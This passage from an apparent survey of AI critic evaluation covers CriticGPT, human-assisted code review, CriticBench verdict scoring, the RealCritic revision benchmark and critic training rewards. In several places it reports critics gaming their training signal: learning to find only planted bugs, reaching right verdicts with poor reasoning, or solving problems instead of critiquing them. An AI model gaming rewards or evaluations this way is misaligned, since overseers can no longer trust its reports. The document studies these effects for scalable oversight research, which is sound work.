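Suppose one candidate critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique is chosen. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one is chosen. The team tried four settings, at which CriticGPT's critiques quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages. Higher settings made the critiques more comprehensive but also added more spurious claims. Most of the published results use the setting that averages four.

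McAleese and colleagues traced this curve but couldn't determine which point on it was best. The critiques were meant to help people produce better training data, so the best setting is the one that leads to the best trained model. Finding it would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would improve the data, but noted that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones.

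### People working with the critic

To test people working with CriticGPT, the team gave contractors a form prefilled with its comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones.

The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than critiques people wrote alone, and had fewer nitpicks and invented flaws than CriticGPT's. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by removing bad comments. For a given level of comprehensiveness, people working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the model alone did at any setting.

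In its announcement of the work, OpenAI said that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the 60.4% in the table above, which measures how often another contractor preferred the helped contractor's critique, not how often the helped contractor was right. It is no higher than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone against a person, so removing the bad comments did not detectably increase overall preference.

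An independent experiment, reported by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found less benefit. The team had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of programs containing planted quality problems. Each developer was asked to review one program without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4 without special training as a critic), and one starting from a review that was presented as automatic but listed every planted problem. Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and looked mostly at the parts of the code it mentioned. When they started from its review, they reported more low-severity issues than when unaided, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

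Developers did not save time with the complete list of planted problems either, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The assumption that checking a criticism takes less effort than finding the flaw may well hold for a single comment, but a reviewer who is responsible for the whole program still has to read the rest of it.

OpenAI's contractors reviewed shorter pieces of code with a critic trained for the task, and many of their planted bugs were hard for people to find. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Comparing total numbers of issues does not reveal reviewers' tendency to look only where the model points, which would do the most harm when the critic misses something.

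### What a named bug adds, and what it costs

Recording the bug in advance made raters much more consistent. They agreed more often on whether a critique included the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared two critiques of low-rated code from ChatGPT's ordinary data, with no bug identified for them, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. The planted bugs were also more severe, which may explain some of the improvement, since a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to mark down.

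Agreement mattered for training as well as scoring. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The team suspects that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. They judged the results too weak to be worth a human evaluation, so they used GPT-4 instead of human raters for this comparison.

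However, CriticGPT became specialised in planted bugs. Without the search procedure, it did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. The team reports that it had learned to omit many types of error that contractors rarely planted. This is to be expected from its training, because finding the recorded bug was the surest way to win a comparison and commenting on anything else risked a nitpick. On natural bugs, this version could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it was more cautious and partly because it had received less training computation. A team that measured only critique-bug inclusion on planted bugs would have missed this problem.

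McAleese and colleagues also used planted bugs to study whether a model can detect flaws that it does not describe. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues had found that a model's scores for answers were a better guide to quality than its critiques. On code, McAleese and colleagues examined the 10% of cases in which their largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether the code had a planted bug. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's verdict is therefore an unreliable measure of what a model of the same family can find, and the team left open whether models detect flaws that they do not describe.

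### A second look at "flawless" answers

Every answer in both test sets had a flaw that somebody had recorded. The team also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. Whenever the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers marked as flawless.

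The two percentages have different denominators because the 24% covers only answers for which CriticGPT had named a problem, while the check without critiques did not select answers this way. If CriticGPT tended to object to worse answers, a second contractor might have lowered the ratings of more than 6% of those answers without seeing critiques. Contractors may also have accepted some invented flaws. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing them. Nobody had a list of the real flaws, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. It does show that a first rater's "flawless" rating was unreliable, and that a critic could help people decide which answers to recheck. When the team prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward scores, they found problems more often and saw fewer invented flaws.

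### Choosing the correct program

The team also measured human judgement directly in one experiment. They took difficult programming competition problems, each with a suite of tests to establish whether a program is correct. For each problem, they collected one program that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program without running the code, and some of them saw a model-written critique of each program.

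The critiques did not help significantly, and the small improvement in the results could be due to chance. Contractors were less accurate on harder problems, so a useful critic had plenty of room to help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in computation. ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so the team had to generate many programs to find one that passed. The critic had one attempt at each program and could not spot the bugs in the failing ones. The experiment also used an early critic without the search procedure, so it is weak evidence of what later critics can do.

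This test is nevertheless the closest in the study to the purpose of scalable oversight, because contractors could succeed only by choosing the correct program, however much they liked the critique. The 2022 team had planned a similar test for summaries but dropped it after inconclusive results. Both projects provide much stronger evidence that critiques help people identify flaws than that they help people reach the right decision.

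### Code review after CriticGPT

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it was beginning to add similar models to the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's later code reviewer, said that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The later reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given one short answer. By October 2025, the later reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

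When an AI reviewer is in daily use, it is possible to measure how often programmers act on its comments, which CriticGPT's evaluation did not do. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of such a reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The OpenAI figure counts any change that addresses a comment, while the other study counts only adopted suggestions, so the gap between 52.7% and 16.6% does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Acting on a comment also does not prove that the comment was right.

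A later benchmark, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), compared natural and planted bugs on the same 42 hardware designs, written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The natural bugs were mistakes by code-writing models, and the planted ones came from automatically changing a single operator. Across twelve models, reviewers accepted 28 of 504 modules with natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 with planted bugs (1.8%). In OpenAI's data, by contrast, the planted bugs were harder to catch, at least for people. The difficulty of a planted bug evidently depends on the method used to plant it, since a contractor trying to defeat a critic produces a very different bug from a swapped operator.

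Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap. Their best model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. Little of this gap can confidently be attributed to the bugs being planted, because the two sets also differed in length and the answer key for the real changes was crude. The typical real change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 lines for those with planted bugs. The answer key treated whatever lines a programmer had altered in a fix as the location of the bug.

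Answer keys can be wrong in more careful work too. Mahmud found six "buggy" modules that were equivalent to the correct version and failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Before he removed them, they made up half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports the opposite error in 79 short Python and Java programs, which had passed an audit as correct but proved defective. A critic that described one of those defects would have been marked as inventing a flaw.

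Every program in CriticGPT's two main test sets contained a bug, so the sets could not be used to measure how often the critic would object to a correct program. Objecting to correct code has become a more common mistake than missing a bug. On Mahmud's main test set, twelve models wrongly rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. In Farrag's study, six models from 2026 accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, and 99.5% of their explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect, as graded by judge models. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

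Rejecting even 5.9% of correct programs can matter a great deal when most programs are correct. If 10 of every 100 programs have a bug, a reviewer with these error rates will reject nearly all 10 and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections will be false alarms.

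## CriticBench: scoring a critique by its verdict

Counts of wrongly rejected programs, such as Mahmud's, depend only on verdicts. Checking verdicts against an answer key is also the easiest way to score critiques automatically. A critique counts as good if its verdict is right, and nobody has to read the rest of it.

### Two benchmarks with one name

Two separate benchmarks called CriticBench use this method. Luo, Lin and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the first in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). They took questions from existing test sets in grade-school mathematics, Python programming and common misconceptions. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote up to 100 answers to each question, about 780,000 in all, and the team selected 3,234 of these, half of them correct.

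CriticBench selects wrong answers that are likely to fool a critic. For mathematics and misconceptions, it samples from the answers that gave the most common wrong result. For code, it uses the programs that passed the most tests but failed at least one.

The critic had to analyse each answer before giving a verdict, but Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict. They justified this with earlier findings that models with sound reasoning also tend to reach the right final answer. On the code questions, their strongest pretrained model gave the right verdict 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

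Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) covered more subjects in *CriticBench*. They collected about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions from 15 datasets on subjects including mathematics, common sense and code. A program checked them against the answer key, GPT-4 checked them again, and people settled any disagreements.

CriticBench gives each critic an F1 score for spotting wrong answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. Both count whole answers, not the flaws or claims within them. GPT-4 scored 81.6 when it gave a verdict with no analysis and 78.8 when the prompt asked for an analysis first, so a model can do well on this benchmark without writing a critique.

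### The human audit

Tang and colleagues tested whether critiques with the right verdict are also good critiques. They took 100 mathematics problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique the solutions. Graduate students in science and technical subjects then compared each critique with a reference solution and rated it as high or low quality.

| Rating | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
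|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 55.3% (68) | 14.6% (18) | 69.9% (86) |
| Poor | 26.0% (32) | 4.1% (5) | 30.1% (37) |
| Total | 81.3% (100) | 18.7% (23) | 100% (123) |

Tang and colleagues published only the percentages. These cannot come from 100 critiques, which would give whole numbers. The smallest total that fits is 123, and the counts in brackets assume it. Three results follow from the table:

- Of the critiques with the right verdict, 26.0/81.3 = 32% were poor.
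- Of the poor critiques, 26.0/30.1 = 86% had the right verdict, so verdict matching would have counted them as good.
- Of the critiques with the wrong verdict, 14.6/18.7 = 78% were good, compared with 55.3/81.3 = 68% of those with the right one.

Verdict matching misclassifies 86% of low-quality critiques, according to Tang and colleagues' figures. They write that it misclassifies about 30%, but that is the share of all critiques that were low-quality.

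The third result is odd because it suggests that a critic is more helpful when it reaches the wrong conclusion. The rating instructions explain this result. Raters decided whether a single statement about the critique was true, instead of judging the critique's overall quality. The statement depended on the solution and the verdict.

| Solution | Verdict | The critique is poor if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | it fails to identify the true error |
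| Correct | Correct | it claims that a step contains an error |
| Wrong | Correct | it contradicts its verdict by pointing out an error |
| Correct | Wrong | it contradicts its verdict by confirming every step |

The last two rows test only whether a critique is consistent with its own verdict. A critique that invents a flaw to justify rejecting a correct solution therefore counts as good. A critique that finds the real error in a wrong solution but then calls the solution correct counts as poor, even though a reader could learn more from it.

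The 78% therefore results from the instructions. It also comes from only 23 critiques, and the ten-percentage-point gap is about one standard error. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when models compared two answers, a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique, which is nearly the opposite result.

The 86% also depends on the instructions. If all 23 critiques with the wrong verdict counted as poor, there would be 55 poor critiques, and the share of them with the right verdict would fall from 86% to 58% (32 of 55). Verdict matching would then agree with the ratings for 74% of critiques instead of 59%.

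The 32% is the audit's most useful result, and it does not depend on the last two rows. With 100 critiques, its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 42%. However, it comes from only one critic and one subject. Tang and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed, and they do not separate critiques that missed the true error from those that invented an error in a correct solution. The audit is good evidence that many critiques with the right verdict are poor, but it provides only a rough estimate of how many.

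### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Other studies have found similar rates. Wang and colleagues report that when models, even strong ones, chose correctly between two answers, 20–30% of their critiques were flawed. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from those of a human critique, so some of these critiques may have been sound but unusual.

Their explanation also weakens Luo and colleagues' reason for ignoring the analysis. A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so a model that reasons badly will seldom reach the right one by luck. This is much more likely with a verdict, which has only two possible values. The link between sound reasoning and correct results in problem solving may therefore not carry over to critiques.

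Even in problem solving, the link weakens as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final results. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set of Olympiad-level problems. This creates a second difficulty for verdict matching. If the answer key covers only final results, a critic that rejects one of these solutions for a real error loses the point.

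Two critics can also have similar verdict accuracy but very different reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini compared two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and both chose the set that human experts preferred. The experts had objected that the other set left out the product's name and exceeded the limit, and o3 made both points. o3-mini praised the winning set for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. Across the test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less often than o3's did.

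### Guessing from base rates

A critic can also score well by giving the same verdict every time. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A critic that rejects everything has a precision of 0.5163 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is

2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) ≈ 0.681

That is 68.1 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. Of the 17 models Lin and colleagues tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored higher, and GPT-3.5 did so with just one of three prompts. The published baseline for random guessing, 50.8, is based on a critic that rejects half the answers, so it makes weak critics look better than they are. Luo and colleagues' benchmark has less of this problem because it uses plain accuracy on a balanced set, where a critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

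Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, propose testing critics on pairs of medical notes that differ by one sentence, which is correct in one note and contains an error in the other. The critic sees the notes separately and gets credit only if it flags the note with the error and accepts the correct one. A critic that always gives the same verdict therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

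Thirteen of the 15 models tested averaged less than 25%. On one test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest scores on pairs. These were all open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, scored 42% on the one set it was given.

### Solving the problem without reading the answer

A capable critic can judge an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing final results. Its verdict will usually be right, but this comparison doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

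In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions and recorded the first false step in each flawed one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions rejected and the share of sound ones accepted. A rule that rejects any solution whose final result differs from the answer key scored 0.888, while eight language models that read the working without the key averaged 0.637. But the rule cannot locate errors, and it accepted all 24 solutions that reached the correct result through a false step.

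A model with an answer key can also compare results instead of reading the solution. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models a false key that agreed with a solution's wrong result. The share of these flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In more than half of the cases where a model had found the exact first error without a key, it accepted the solution when given the false key.

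Some tests try to prevent this with instructions. One prompt in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tells the critic not to solve the problem, but the verdict alone doesn't reveal whether the critic complied. Solving the problem is also a legitimate way to check an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as verification and reserves "shortcut" for verdicts that rely on other participants' claims. The objection to allowing it is that the score then measures skill at solving problems. A person who has to repair the answer, or who doubts the verdict, still needs to know what is wrong with the answer.

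### When a verdict is enough

Verdicts are adequate when the critic serves only as a filter, because nobody reads the critiques and a bad reason for a correct verdict does no harm. Luo and colleagues had models write 64 solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem. On problems where the solutions disagreed most, the same model discarded the solutions it judged wrong, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4.

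Lin and colleagues defend scoring critiques by their verdicts on broader grounds. They argue that detailed criteria suit only particular tasks, that reliable human ratings are expensive, and that using GPT-4 as a judge introduces its errors and makes it impossible to evaluate GPT-4 itself. They also argue that the most important part of a critique in reasoning tasks is judging whether there is an error.

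These are good reasons to use verdicts as a first test. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones is unlikely to explain the difference well. But verdicts can only be scored correctly if the answer key is right. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in physics and other subjects, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective.

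### Asking where the error is

Many newer benchmarks require the critic to locate the error. In ProcessBench, an early example with 3,400 mathematics solutions, the critic must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues score the critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A critic scores zero if it accepts every solution or always names the first step, so guessing from base rates no longer works. Knowing the correct final answer doesn't reveal the wrong step either.

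Locating errors is much harder than detecting them. Without the answer key, the models in Yeadon and colleagues' study flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but identified the step containing the error in only 26%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on the actions of AI agents, reports a smaller gap: the best model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly and found the first error 65.8% of the time. The two scores were strongly correlated across models (*r* = 0.90), so accuracy on individual steps may be good enough for a rough ranking of critics.

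People also find it harder to agree on the location. Yeadon and colleagues obtained one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between language models. The two sets matched on whether the final result was correct for 96% of solutions, but where both marked a false step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because three of up to five experts could not agree, so the remaining errors are probably the clearer ones. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of errors that span several steps, where exact matching would penalise a reasonable critique.

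A critique may locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. Models in Zhang and Beheshti's study sometimes flagged both the note containing an error and the paired note in which the same sentence was correct. In these cases they had often cited the right sentence in the flawed note, in an average of 70% of such pairs on one test set. A test that used only flawed notes and scored only the location would have given them credit.

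In *MMErroR* (2026), which tests models on problems with images, telling a model which step was wrong made it slightly more likely to reach the correct answer. Telling it the type of error helped more.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critic must locate the flaw and support its claim with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique counts only if a verifier upholds it, so a lucky verdict with no support earns no credit. This method works best for flaws that a short calculation or test can expose. If a critic claims that a proof lacks a justification, the verifier has to judge whether the gap is real.

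## RealCritic: scoring a critique by the revision it produces

After their audit showed how often a poor critique ends in the right verdict, Tang and colleagues built RealCritic, a benchmark that scores the revision instead. It contains 2,093 model-written solutions to questions from eight existing test sets. Five sets cover mathematics, from school exercises to Olympiad problems, and three consist of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science.

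The critic checks a solution step by step and stops at the first error it finds. In the same reply, it writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error and continues from there. If it finds no error, it repeats the original final answer. The critic's score is the share of its corrected solutions that end in the right answer, so nobody has to grade the critique itself.

In one problem, Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, Shawn takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they mow together in two hours. The solution rounded Dennis's and Edward's shares down from 2.5 lawns each to 2, which gave a total of 9. The critique objected to the rounding because the three work together, and the corrected answer was 10. A muddled objection would have received the same score if the corrected answer had still been 10.

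About half of the solutions are correct, and on these the critic only has to keep the final answer. RealCritic uses correct solutions from weaker models where possible, because their working is more likely to contain flaws. But a critic gets no extra credit for finding such a flaw, and no penalty for inventing one if it still reaches the same answer.

### Correcting its own answers and other models' answers

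In self-critique, a model solves a question and then critiques and corrects its own solution. In cross-critique, it critiques and corrects a solution from another model. Both can run for several rounds.

| Average accuracy over eight tasks (%) | Solving directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
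| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Only o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, improved its own answers on average. Its 3.3-point average gain depends on two test sets. It gained most on these, with 24.0 points on college mathematics and 19.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Without them, it lost 2.9 points on average. On both sets, its direct answers had been far worse than every other model's. On ARC, for example, it scored 68.1%, while the others scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. A capable model is unlikely to find school science that hard, so some of its direct answers may have failed for another reason, such as their format.

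In cross-critique, all six models scored above the roughly 50% that a critic would get by approving every solution. However, four of them scored lower than when they solved the same questions directly, without being given a solution.

Over several rounds, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Math became steadily less effective, while o1-mini kept its advantage. The prompt for each new round began, "Are you sure your critic is correct?", which may have pushed models to change answers that were already right.

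### The arithmetic of a revision

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy as

gain = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Suppose half of the answers are initially right, and revision with a critique fixes 40% of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If the same reviser without a critique fixes 35% and also breaks 10%, accuracy rises by 12.5 points, so the critique contributes only 2.5 of the 15 points.

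The gain also depends on how good the answers were to begin with. With the same critique and the same rates, but with 90% of answers right at the start, the result is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.05, a loss of 5 points. Two of Zhang's results, both for models revising their own answers without outside help, show this effect clearly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic problems | Llama 3.1 70B on yes-or-no reading questions |
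|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers broken | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model fixed the same share of its errors and broke a much smaller share of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell. A revision score published without *f* and *b* can therefore reflect the original answers more than the critic.

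The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often models in RealCritic turned correct solutions into wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 41.5% of a separate set of wrong solutions, and on the balanced set it finished 5.8 points above the 50% baseline. If it fixed the same share of wrong solutions in the balanced set, it must have broken about 30% of the correct ones. The same calculation gives 20% for Qwen2.5-Math and 25% for Qwen2.5.

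### Self-correction in newer models

RealCritic's finding about self-critique is based on models available at the start of 2025. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged across the models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. The improvement was most consistent on logic problems like 3-SAT, where a proposed answer is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these problems, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

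These gains are good evidence that newer models can correct themselves, but weaker evidence about their critiques. On the logic problems, the models revised their answers without first writing a critique. On two sets of hard reasoning questions, they wrote a critique first, and DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% on the open-ended questions in one set. But Stav and colleagues did not compare this with the result of revising without a critique.

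Some of the gains may come from guessing again rather than finding errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers and replaced a slightly larger number of wrong answers with right ones.

### Solving the problem afresh

A critic can also ignore its own critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues worded their instructions to discourage this and designed a check for it. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks each critique for two signs: a solution that comes before the critique, and a correction that avoids the identified error instead of repairing it. Experts reviewed a sample of 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so the team made the check an optional part of scoring.

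This check covers only the written text. A reasoning model such as o1-mini may solve the problem before it writes anything, and its critique will still appear to follow the rules.

A more informative test is to change the feedback and see whether the revision gets worse. Kim and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revise the same drafts with four kinds of feedback. The drafts were responses to a range of writing tasks and averaged 72.33 out of 100.

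| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain would have come from revising without feedback. The third row shows that the critique's specific content helped, since not just any text in the form of a critique prompts a better revision.

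Extra computation may also explain why a revision improves, and in OpenAI's 2022 experiment it seemed to help summaries at least as much as critiques did. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tests this for AI agents that shop online and carry out simulated science tasks. With the same computing budget, a second attempt improved much more when a critique guided it.

### The reviser's share of the score

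In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the revision, so a high score may come from good criticism or from good problem-solving. Other researchers keep the reviser fixed and change only the critic. Li and colleagues, for example, supplement their key-point scores with revisions by two fixed models, because comparing a critique with a reference critique does not fully capture whether a reviser can act on it.

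A fixed reviser makes the comparison between critics fairer, but the choice of reviser still matters. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) separately varied the sizes of the answer writer, the critic and the reviser, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On a task of making programs faster, varying the critic's size changed the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, while varying the reviser's size changed it by up to 50. On a meeting-planning task, the largest changes were 9 points for the critic and 32 for the reviser.

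In these experiments, even the smallest critic raised meeting-plan scores by about 10 points over revision without a critique. But the test barely distinguished it from a critic more than fifty times its size. In one example, the small critic noticed that a meeting was too short, while the large one also noticed that another meeting fell outside the person's available hours. A strong reviser may fix the second problem without being told about it, which would hide the difference between the two critiques.

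A weak reviser can waste a good critique or even make the answer worse by trying to follow it. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser spoiled correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the reviser followed bad advice that the largest reviser ignored.

Ambitious advice can fail in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' study, a small critic model suggested adding a rival to a draft martial-arts story built around calligraphy and giving the mentor a larger role. The reviser made most of these changes. A larger critic proposed reworking the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue together. A judge model rated the larger critic's advice higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it. The reviser scored 3.50 for following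 the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for the small critic's. An experienced novelist might have found the larger critic's advice much more useful.

### Critiques that give away the answer

The easiest way to make a revision correct is to include the answer in the critique. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that was told to stop at the first wrong step but often continued to the end of the problem and stated the correct result. Its critiques raised a reviser's score on a mathematics test from 74.0% to 80.0%, while critiques from a model trained to explain errors raised the same reviser's score to 77.2%. *DeepCritic* lists the 80.0% result separately because it depends heavily on the critic's own ability to solve the problem.

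One remedy is to remove the answer from the feedback before the reviser sees it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) uses a program to mask any passage that reveals the correct answer. This is simple when the answer is a number but harder for code or an essay, where a specific suggestion may contain most of the solution.

Giving away the answer is a problem when the score is supposed to measure explanation, but not when the only aim is a better result. RealCritic cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer, because the critic writes the correction itself and can always use any answer it has worked out.

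### Training critics on successful revisions

The revision test can also train a critic by rewarding it when the reviser succeeds. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, trained only the critic and kept GPT-3 fixed as the reviser.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to competitive programming. The critic first learned from critiques written with access to the results of running the program. It then wrote several critiques of the same faulty program, and a fixed model revised the program once for each critique. A critique scored 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and training favoured critiques that scored higher than the others for the same program.

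On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, 7.88% of the original programs were correct. One round of revision raised this to 8.36% with an untrained critic, 10.67% with GPT-4o as the critic, and 11.76% with the trained critic. Five rounds with the trained critic raised it to 16.24%. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one round with the trained critic raised the success rate from 20.61% to 23.03%.

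Xie and colleagues report the trained critic's errors as shares of all programs, which makes them look small. After one round, 0.85% of all programs had gone from right to wrong. Only 7.88% were right at the start, so about one in nine correct programs became wrong, compared with nearly one in four with the untrained critic.

On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the ranking of three critics depended on which model wrote and revised the programs. With a Qwen model in that role, the trained critic came first, GPT-4o second and the untrained critic last. With GPT-4o, the order reversed. The gaps were small, at most two percentage points, but the reversal shows that a ranking based on one reviser may not hold for another.

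Training the critic also made the revised programs less similar to the originals. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals. The critic may have learned partly to recommend starting again, which can produce a correct program without identifying what was wrong with the original.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a more direct problem with this kind of reward. They trained critics on school mathematics with three different rewards. Rewarding a correct revision, or improvement over the original, produced cautious critics that encouraged the reviser to keep its answers. These critics caused fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones, but were not much better at getting wrong answers fixed. The third reward, which gave 1 for a fixed answer but only 0.2 for a right answer left intact, produced aggressive critics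 that got more wrong answers fixed but also put more right ones at risk. Under each reward, the critics became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

As a remedy, Xi and colleagues first train the critic on its verdicts alone, then reward successful revisions while continuing to reward correct verdicts. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two rewards. Later projects change how a revision earns credit:

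- *ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on the change from the first answer to the second, so fixing an answer and preserving one count as different outcomes.
- *ProCrit* (2026) treats feedback that produces no observable improvement as neutral, which discourages generic advice.
- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. A correct revision alone would let vague or irrelevant critiques through.

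Kim and colleagues go further and have a judge model read the draft, critique and revision together. A critic trained on the judge's scores produced the 2.78-point gain in the table above. Critics trained only on revision quality or only on critique quality produced gains of 2.11 and 1.90 points, respectively. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters, fifteen times as many as the trained critics, produced a gain of 1.49 points, only about half a point more than revision without feedback.

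### Whether these critiques help people judge

Following the advice "use the standard library's mean function" would fix the faulty Python function in the earlier example, but a reader would not learn from it that the divisor was wrong. The critique "The function returns 6 for the list 2, 4, 6" is less useful as an instruction for fixing the function, but it is much better evidence of the fault because anyone can check it and reject the function.

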